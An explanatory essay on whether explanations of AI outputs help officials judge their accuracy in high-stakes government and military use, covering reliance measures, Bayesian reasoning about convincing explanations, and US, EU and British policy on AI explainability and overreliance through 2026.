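# Does Explaining an AI Model's Output Help People Judge Its Accuracy? Evidence for High-Stakes Government Use

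## What counts as an explanation, and what it means to trust an output

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Users, and often the builders, can see what goes in and what comes out but not why one led to the other. Governments take an interest because officials now act on such outputs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes a US Air Force-funded project to build explainable models so that operators can "fully trust AI systems". But according to the same page, "current explanation techniques tend to be untrustworthy".

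Suppose an analyst is studying satellite and radar images during a war, and software labels a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a mobile missile launcher. A commander may order a strike based on that label, and if it is wrong, the strike may kill the driver of a fuel truck. People have made this mistake without AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, Coalition aircrews reported hitting 100 mobile launchers for Iraq's Scud missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, most of these targets, and possibly all, later appeared to have been decoys, other vehicles or objects with a Scud-like signature.

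Software of this kind exists, at least in research. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses radar images of tanks, howitzers, personnel carriers and a bulldozer, with captions such as "a wheeled amphibious armored scout car". Its test images show the same individual vehicles as its training images, with the radar angled down at 15 degrees instead of 17. The analyst could infer little from a high score on that test about how well the software would identify an unfamiliar vehicle beside a wood.

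The analyst already has the picture, some years of training and perhaps the model's test record. An explanation helps only if it tends to differ between true and false labels and the analyst can see the difference. An explanation that would read just as well in both cases can persuade the analyst, but it provides no information about the vehicle.

### The main kinds of explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards agency NIST, broadly defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, even if it is incorrect or unintelligible. Some explanations describe a model as a whole, but the analyst needs one for a single output, which can take several forms.

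Most experiments have used explanations that highlight parts of the input. To make a heatmap of an image, a program can hide random patches, run the model again on each altered copy and record how the launcher score changes. It then colours the regions that affected the score most. For text, the program colours words. In the analyst's case, the map might highlight the road junction behind the vehicle, which would be a good reason to doubt the output. It might instead highlight a long tube on the vehicle's back, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decoy launcher would have a tube too.

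*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also cautions that most such methods compute associations, which reveal causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that data satisfy even less often. A counterfactual explanation, which is closely related to a heatmap, identifies a change that would have altered the output. For example, the model would have answered "truck" if the tube had been absent.

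A system can also explain its output with similar past examples, by retrieving images from its training data that resemble the new one and showing them with their labels. *Example-Based Explainable AI and its Application for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2023) applies this approach to satellite images. If the analyst gets back five launchers, all in open desert, the match may be close, but the analyst also learns that the training data may include few images of woodland.

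Stated reasoning is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a small model to write this kind of reasoning when describing satellite images of missile sites. In their example, "circular launch pads, a radar system, and a restricted perimeter" lead to the conclusion that the site is probably military. The model found over 80% of the military sites, and 98% of the sites it flagged were military.

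The small model learned to give reasons by reproducing written examples. A larger model wrote long captions for the training images, and the researchers had GPT-4o turn those captions into text that imitated a train of thought. Further training rewarded the small model for using military words about pictures of military sites and for leaving them out about civilian ones. It also rewarded the model for following the reasoning format, whatever the reasoning contained. No step checked whether the launch pads mentioned in the text had actually led the model to its answer.

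A system may also cite sources. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that retrieve references from outside collections and include them in their answers. The launcher label might come with a link to last week's photograph of the same clearing, or to a report that places a missile brigade nearby. The analyst can open and examine these sources, which isn't possible with a heatmap.

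Interpretability research produces accounts of a model's internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity in the network that respond to something recognisable, such as a long cylinder on wheels. They then suppress the pattern and see whether the launcher score drops. The analyst might read that the label depended heavily on the cylinder pattern and hardly at all on a pattern for roads. Usage of "interpretability" varies, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reserves the word for a property of the model itself, which is how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone.

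An explanation can be wrong whether or not the output is correct. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy (whether the label "launcher" is correct) from explanation accuracy (whether the explanation describes how the system reached that label). A model can label a real launcher correctly while its explanation cites a radar dish that played no part. The explanation can also correctly cite the road junction the model relied on. Researchers call explanation accuracy "faithfulness" and have built tests for it.

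### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Trust is a person's belief that a system or an output is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as whether the analyst passes the launcher label up the chain or holds it back. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

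Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is the best choice available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) cites research in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited human instructors with more authority than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. So even if officers report more trust in a system once it offers explanations, they may not catch more false launchers.

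### Four outcomes and two measures

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

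Counting the cells is harder than drawing them. If the analyst and the model both answer "launcher", nobody can tell whether the analyst relied on the model or on the picture. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write the two resulting measures as fractions:

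- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)
- Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

Suppose the analyst judges whether each of 100 images shows a launcher, and then sees the model's label for each. The analyst's first answer matches the model's on 60 images, and 54 of those shared answers are right. The model is right on 25 of the other 40, and the analyst switches to its answer on 10 of those, so relative AI reliance is 10/25, or 40%. The analyst is right on the remaining 15 and keeps the original answer on 12, so relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 80%. The analyst finishes with 76 right answers (54 + 10 + 12), compared with 69 for the analyst alone and 79 for the model alone.

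A colleague who adopted every label without looking would also score 79, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. Judged by final accuracy, this colleague ranks higher despite contributing nothing. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test for a series of decisions, which neither analyst passes. They call reliance appropriate only when the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

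In their own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%, and trust scores barely changed (4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale). A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected this effect. The increase in AI reliance is only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.05), and the participants were crowd workers, so the result is weak evidence about analysts.

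Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes for measuring reliance. Ten experiments use an older scheme that grades every final decision by whether the person followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assess whether the technology's influence did good or harm. If an analyst and a model both mistake a fuel truck for a launcher and the analyst sticks to that answer, the older scheme records overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Two papers' rates of "overreliance" can therefore measure different things. Sixteen of the 22 experiments report final accuracy, but only ten report relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

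Grading by outcome can also be unfair to the person. Suppose a model is right on 95% of such images, and an analyst with nothing else to go on follows it on one of the 5% it gets wrong. That counts as overreliance in the table, even though following the model was sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which judges the policy the person followed rather than the outcome of a single case. Schemmer and colleagues note that when a model's errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is to always follow the model if it performs better than the person on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only when people have some way to tell the model's errors from its correct outputs, and an explanation would have to provide or improve that ability.

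### Accuracy and value

A correct label can be worthless. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a Scud launcher could move five miles from its launch site in ten minutes, which could leave an aircraft 78 square miles to search. If a correct label arrives an hour late, the launcher may already be gone. The label also adds nothing if the analyst had already recognised the launcher, or if the commander would give the same order without it.

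Decision theory measures the value of information by how much it can improve a particular decision on average. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this to explanations. It distinguishes the best performance any decision-maker could achieve with the explanation, the part of the possible gain that people's existing judgement does not already capture, and the actual change in results when people see the explanation. That change can be nil even when the possible gain is large. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) adds that designers should value information by what it reveals about the state of the world that matters to the decision, not just about the AI's prediction. For example, a heatmap may reveal a good deal about why the model answered "launcher" but very little about the vehicle itself.

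An uncertain output can be useful. A 30% chance that a vehicle is a launcher would not justify a strike, but it might justify sending a drone to look. That holds only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that about three in ten vehicles given that score are launchers.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, presents a case in which a submarine's classifier cannot identify a nearby ship. Its top score is 28% for a training ship, which the paper treats as rather civilian, followed by 20% for a military patrol boat. The software warns the officer that the result is inconclusive and offers a heatmap for each label. The heatmap for the military label highlights the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon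 and dives to avoid a collision.

The officer is fictional and the photograph was chosen to make the point, so the story is not evidence that real crews would do as well. It does show a plausible division of labour. The low scores led the officer to look again, the heatmap showed where to look, and the officer's own knowledge of whaling ships settled the question.

### Why high-stakes government work is harder

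Both reliance measures require someone who knows what the vehicle really was. Experimenters choose tasks with known answers, but in war the answer may come months later or never. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors told Air Force Magazine that they could find no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers. This came too late to help anyone who had been hunting them. Without the correct answers, an analyst cannot learn which explanations tend to accompany false labels, and an agency cannot calculate its own rate of overreliance. Raees and Papangelis see a similar problem for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single right answer to score against.

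Reading an explanation also takes time. If a launcher can be five miles away in ten minutes, every minute the analyst spends reading makes a correct label less useful.

Patel (2025) notes that national security agencies do most of their work in classified settings. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that when secret institutions use opaque AI, officials cannot fully see how a system reached its recommendation, and Congress, the courts and the public cannot easily see what officials did with it. An analyst may also lack clearance to open a report that the system cites.

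The experiments rarely involve people who do this kind of work. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

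## What national security policy has said about explanation and trust

Between 2020 and 2026 the US government issued policies on how its military and intelligence agencies should use AI. Several mention explanation, usually with a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "to the extent practicable", but none firmly requires a system to give its user a reason for each output. They put much more weight on testing, training and assigning responsibility to named people. In some policies, explanation is meant to help an analyst answer a sceptical reader or to reveal when a model gets right answers for bad reasons, while in others it is meant to make a system's behaviour easier to predict.

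### The 2020 principles and ethics framework

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The principle closest to explanation is that AI should be "traceable". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* says this means relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

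All of this concerns the system as a whole. An instructor with access to the launcher software's design documents might learn that the developers had tested the model on the same vehicles they trained it on, and could warn analysts not to rely on the score. But the software could meet the principle while giving the analyst only the word "launcher". A separate principle, "reliable", calls for testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life.

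Four months later, the US Intelligence Community went further in its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020). The section "Transparency: Explainability and Interpretability" begins with a reason for wanting explanations: "AI can achieve the anticipated outcome despite using inappropriate criteria." For example, a model might identify launchers correctly because most launchers in its training photographs stood on sand. It would pass any test that used similar photographs, but an explanation that highlighted the sand would reveal the problem. This is a good argument for explaining a model to the people who test it, but a weaker one for explaining each label to an analyst, who may see only one image and so have no pattern to notice.

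The framework then asks staff to use "methods that are explainable and understandable, to the extent practicable". The aim is for users, overseers and the public, as appropriate, to understand "how and why the AI generated its outputs". No other US document discussed here states so clearly that users should receive an account of outputs. Even so, its introduction describes the framework as a guide and "not a checklist", and the section consists mostly of questions for staff to consider:

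- What level of explainability does the purpose require, and how will the agency obtain it if an outside company built the AI? Does it conform with the community's analytic standards?
- How do staff mark outputs to show that they came from an AI?
- How might an analyst respond to an intelligence consumer who asks, "How do you know this?"
- How did the agency independently verify the results?
- Has the agency documented that machine errors may differ from human errors?

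According to the hints accompanying the third question, staff should be ready to describe the datasets and tools behind the output and how they assessed accuracy. An analyst could do this without knowing why the model gave that output. The fourth question is about verification, which doesn't require an explanation either, although one might help the analyst decide where to look.

The framework is firmer about testing than about explainability. Every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment, whereas explainable methods are to be used where practicable. The framework also includes questions about what the accountable person needs to know to judge the AI's reliability and accuracy, and how involving that person may produce cognitive biases. A companion US document, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, promises "appropriate transparency"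 to the public and to customers about AI methods and uses, but does not mention explaining outputs.

### The 2023 weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, and it is binding. It requires designers to use, as appropriate, technology and data that staff can inspect and audit and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". How much is appropriate depends on what could happen if the weapon struck something by mistake or an intruder interfered with it.

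"Explainable by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology. It does not require a weapon to explain to its operator why it selected a target. Operators instead get an interface that trained people can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the directive, these allow operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. An operator can learn from status feedback that a missile is tracking something, but not whether it is a launcher or a fuel truck.

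The directive relies on verification, validation and realistic testing, combined with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Explanation is one of several design features, alongside anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity.

The directive is also limited to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover software that labels a vehicle for an analyst, who then passes the label to a commander. The policy with the strongest wording on explanation therefore does not clearly apply to the people who regularly weigh AI advice.

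### The 2024 rules on overreliance

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, was President Biden's main order on AI in national security. It mentions interpretability only as a possible research topic, alongside topics such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) and human-AI interaction. It also lists "lack of transparency" among the risks that agencies should manage, but this refers to gaps in agencies' documentation and the public's limited access to classified information, not to models whose outputs nobody can explain.

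Overreliance appears under a different heading, "lack of accountability", where the concern is that training and guidance may not be enough to reduce it. Another listed risk is that operators "may not fully understand the capabilities and limitations" of their systems, which could impair their judgement. In both cases, the drafters treated misplaced trust mainly as a gap in staff's general knowledge of a system.

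The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, released in October 2024, set out detailed rules. It does not require explanations of AI outputs. It opens with the standard that systems should perform well enough for government personnel to "have trust and confidence in using" them, so performance is supposed to justify trust. The rest consists of bans, a list of high-impact uses, and minimum practices for those uses. Within 180 days, agencies had to begin following these practices before using AI in high-impact ways. A use counted as high-impact if, among other things, the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security or safety.

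Under one of the bans, agencies could not distribute an intelligence report or analysis based solely on AI outputs unless it carried warnings that let the reader recognise this. Readers learn from such a warning where the analysis came from, but not the model's reasons or its error rate. If every AI-written report carries the same warning, readers cannot use it to separate good reports from bad ones, and some may discount them all. Using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence was also presumed high-impact, so the minimum practices applied too.

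The minimum practices included "processes, including training, to mitigate the risk of overreliance on AI systems", and the framework named automation bias as an example. Agencies had to work out which processes would succeed. They also had to monitor whether their risk mitigation measures were sufficient, which in principle included training against overreliance. But the framework set no measure of overreliance, so an agency could have counted completed courses without finding out whether the training helped its analysts reject more wrong labels.

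The framework required operators to be trained on the particular system, including its limitations and "expected modes of failure", and to have a general knowledge of how it functions in the setting where they use it. This is as close as the framework came to requiring explanation. Such training could help a good deal in practice, because an analyst who knows that a model often mistakes fuel trucks for launchers has a reason to double-check a "launcher" label, even if the software doesn't show how it reached that label.

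Under the framework, agencies also had to test the system in a realistic context and could not use it unless the test confirmed that it would perform as intended. Where practicable, a reviewing authority outside the development team had to evaluate it too. The framework required "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions, with clear accountability, but it did not specify what the overseer should be able to see. Under a separate rule, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by the trained staff responsible for those estimates.

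If AI informed an adverse decision about a federal employee, such as denying them access to classified information, the agency had to tell the employee that it had used AI. Where practicable, the employee could appeal to a human. The agency did not have to explain what the AI had produced or why.

Explanation does come in through a footnote, which encourages agencies to adopt further good practices from a list of other documents. One of these, the intelligence community's 2020 ethics framework, recommends methods that are explainable "to the extent practicable". Agencies did not have to adopt the framework, and the practice was optional within it. A chief AI officer could waive even a minimum practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

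### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) addresses the problem more directly than either of the 2024 documents. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models) are "poorly understood" and that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict, and therefore makes advanced AI challenging to use in defence and other applications "where lives are at stake".

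In this argument, explanation mainly helps the people who build, test and approve a system. If they know why a model produces its outputs, they can better predict what it will do in a setting they have not tested, and so decide whether to field it. An analyst with one satellite image instead needs to know whether the model is right about that image. The two problems are related, but research could improve predictions of a model's general behavior without giving the analyst anything new to examine.

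As a remedy, the plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a development programme on interpretability, control and resistance to adversarial attack. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security flaws. It does not recommend holding back unexplained systems in the meantime, and it directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their adoption of AI with that of rivals and to adapt accordingly. The plan also describes rigorous evaluations as a critical tool for measuring reliability, so it supports both testing and explanation.

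The call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness is a short passage, among more than a dozen topics in the first part of a plan devoted largely to faster innovation and adoption. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, generously placed it "at the heart" of the plan. Still, the passage is an unusually frank admission for a government to make about technology it was trying to buy.

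### NSPM-11 and its silence on explanation

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum that replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Neither explanation nor interpretability appears anywhere in its text. The assurance pillar instead rests on four qualities, which the memorandum defines:

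- **Reliability:** the system can perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- **Robustness:** it can maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- **Steerability:** people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

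The launcher software would be reliable if it met its required accuracy on the kind of images it was built for, and robust if it still did well when the vehicle stood beside a wood instead of in a desert. It would be steerable if its developers could, for example, make it favour caution over speed, and controllable if someone could notice a run of false labels and take the software out of service. Knowing that it had these properties would help an agency decide whether to use it, but would not help the analyst identify which of today's labels is false.

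The memorandum covers some of the same ground as the 2024 framework, but in much less detail:

| Subject | Framework of October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining outputs | No requirement | No mention |
| Overreliance | Processes and training to reduce it | No mention |
| Reports based only on AI | Warning to the reader | No mention |
| Testing | Realistic test before high-impact use, with independent evaluation where practicable | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification; standard methods due in 120 days |
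| Training | The particular system, its limits and likely failures | A curriculum on AI's capabilities, limitations and implications |
| Human responsibility | Oversight of AI-based decisions, with clear accountability | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties obligations |

Critics read the new memorandum, NSPM-11, as a removal of safeguards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected within days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the old framework banned certain uses and set minimum practices for risky ones, while NSPM-11 "provides no such framework". It adds that agencies get little information about how to keep AI consistent with constitutional rights. EPIC focuses on rights and privacy and does not mention explainability. Small Wars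 Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

On this reading, the omission of explanation is part of a general loss of interest in how people use AI outputs. The research priorities partly support this. The Action Plan had named interpretability as a problem to solve, but NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on its four qualities, and interpretability is not one of them.

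The administration says earlier governments had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get advanced and reliable systems to users while ensuring responsible use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group outside government that had applauded the Action Plan's passage on interpretability, also welcomed the memorandum, as the title of Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* indicates.

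A defender could add that agencies can measure reliability and robustness, while nobody had shown that "explainable" systems lead analysts to better decisions. Research on steerability may also include interpretability, since it is hard to shape a model's internal behaviour without some way of examining it. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 but not the Action Plan.

The defenders have the better case on explanation, because the 2024 rules never required it and the new memorandum removed no such duty. But the 2024 framework required agencies to address overreliance, in which people accept wrong outputs, and NSPM-11 does not. The four qualities in NSPM-11 all describe the system, so an agency could achieve all four without learning whether its analysts can spot a false label.

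### Trust in the supplier

NSPM-11 speaks of confidence in the availability of AI tools: "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". The background is a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The headline *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the new memorandum to this dispute. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company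 can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that it also directs agencies to end contracts with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Better explanations of Claude's outputs would not have settled the dispute, which was about who should control the model and for what purposes.

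### The follow-up rules and Congress

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. It gave the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the weapons directive. A governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due the same day. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due a month later, for White House review before any publication.

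The weapons directive matters for explanation mainly because it requires technology to be "explainable by relevant personnel". An update to the directive was still pending on 24 July. If the revised version dropped those words, the Pentagon would lose its firmest written commitment to explainability. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring told clients in June that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. On 24 July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a limited revision of the directive's definitions.

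Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, was worried by the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire, whether from autonomous weapons or from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The second category includes software like the launcher classifier, which the 2023 directive probably does not cover. Gallego also asked for details of any measures to offset the risk if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Like EPIC, he asked about safeguards and responsibility, and none of the letter's six numbered questions concerns explanation.

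A rule on overreliance could return in the governance policy. Under NSPM-11, that policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the White House budget office's guidance for civilian agencies. The policy must also include requirements for implementation and reporting, which the June memorandum largely lacks.

The 2020 ethics framework predates NSM-25, so the repeal of NSM-25 did not affect the framework's passage on explainable methods. But NSPM-11 requires agencies to align every relevant policy with the new memorandum and to review those policies each year. In July 2026, the US Intelligence Community's website still listed both the 2020 framework and the 2024 framework that the president had rescinded in June. An intelligence officer who looked up the rules there that summer could have concluded that the duty to reduce overreliance was still in force.

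Congress has considered putting parts of the weapons policy into law, where a new administration could not change them by memorandum. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, they would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill also refers to human judgement but does not detail what that would look like, so it leaves open what a person must know about an output before acting on it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", but a conscientious officer could still order the wrong strike if given a false label and no way to recognise it.

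### European and British approaches

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers explanation in more detail than any of the American documents. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses. If an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

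This right to an explanation helps someone understand or contest a decision after it is made, but it does little for the official who has to judge the output beforehand. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule relies on verification rather than an explanation of the system's output, although lawmakers can lift it for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

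None of these duties applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could cover a border agency that uses a classifier to assess asylum claims, but it would not cover an army that uses similar software to find missile launchers.

British defence policy has no such gap, because the Ministry of Defence wrote its principles for its own forces. The "understanding" principle in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires AI-enabled systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The wording resembles the Pentagon's "traceable" but expressly includes outputs. The ministry accepted that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully. For those, it asks for the ability to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable for it. A later directive, *Dependable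 AI in Defence* (2024), sets out how the ministry's teams should put the principles into practice.

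## When an explanation can show that an output is right

An officer can understand how software came to label a vehicle a "launcher" and still not know whether the label is right. Under British policy, the right people should understand AI outputs, presumably so that they can judge them better. Whether understanding helps depends on how often wrong labels come with explanations as good as those for right ones.

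### Bayes' rule and convincing explanations

Suppose the launcher software is right in 80 of every 100 cases, and each label comes with an explanation that the analyst finds either convincing or unconvincing. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a label is right once the analyst has found its explanation convincing:

P(right | convincing) = P(convincing | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(convincing | right) × P(right) + P(convincing | wrong) × P(wrong)]

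The chance that a label with a convincing explanation is right is the number of right labels with convincing explanations divided by the number of all labels with convincing explanations. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 labels right, and convincing explanations accompany 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 right labels and 16 wrong ones, so a convincing explanation raises the chance of being right from 80% to about 82%. An unconvincing one lowers it to about 67%. An analyst who accepts any label that is more likely right than wrong would accept both kinds, and a commander who needs 90% certainty would act on neither. The explanations could change a decision only if the required certainty were between 67% and 82%.

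The picture is very different if only 30% of wrong labels come with convincing explanations:

| Per 100 labels | 80% of wrong labels look convincing | 30% of wrong labels look convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing: right and wrong labels | 72 and 16 | 72 and 6 |
| Chance of being right if convincing | 82% | 92% |
| Unconvincing: right and wrong labels | 8 and 4 | 8 and 14 |
| Chance of being right if unconvincing | 67% | 36% |
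| Errors among the unconvincing labels | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The analyst can now catch 14 of the 20 errors by rechecking the 22 unconvincing cases, whereas rechecking 22 cases at random would catch four or five. The explanations of right labels are equally convincing in both columns, so all of the improvement comes from less convincing explanations of wrong labels. A designer who tests explanations only on correct outputs therefore cannot tell which column describes the system.

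*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an extreme example using two heatmaps of one photograph of a Siberian husky. The heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the heatmap of the evidence for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct answer, which here looks sensible because it highlights the dog.

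Intelligence agencies have long known this way of weighing evidence. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes CIA-sponsored research that used a shorter form of the rule, R = P × L. P is the odds before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. For the launcher software, P is 4 to 1. In the table's first column, a convincing explanation has an L of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1. In the second column, L is 90/30, or 3, which raises them to 12 to 1. Evidence with an L of 1 doesn't help an analyst choose between the hypotheses, and *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a checklist for intelligence analysts, advises deleting it.

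In the calculations, an explanation is equally convincing to every analyst. In practice, an analyst who already expects a launcher will probably find a heatmap of a long tube more convincing than an analyst who expects a truck would. Zlotnick saw the same problem with human sources. He suggests that an analyst who doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana in 1962 may have done so because shipping missiles there seemed too foolish for Moscow. If an analyst's prior belief decides whether an explanation is convincing, treating the explanation as new evidence counts that belief twice.

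Explanations may also make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found this effect in 14 AI models that graded answers. When given plausible explanations, the models rejected correct answers about 11 percentage points less often, but they also rejected wrong answers less often, by a similar amount. This can raise the overall accuracy of a grader that initially rejects too many answers, even though it catches fewer errors. Two studies suggest the same pattern in people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right.

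### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a program that determines whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the program outputs only "yes", a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Computer science has many such problems, where finding a solution may take enormous work but checking a proposed one is quick.

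A program predicting that a released prisoner will commit another crime might list the prisoner's age and past convictions as its main reasons. A judge can agree that both matter and still be hardly any closer to knowing what the prisoner will do, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the judge nor the program can observe. Much intelligence work has the same problem. An analyst can't confirm a forecast that a country will invade its neighbour next month by following its explanation, as one can confirm a route through a maze by tracing it to the exit.

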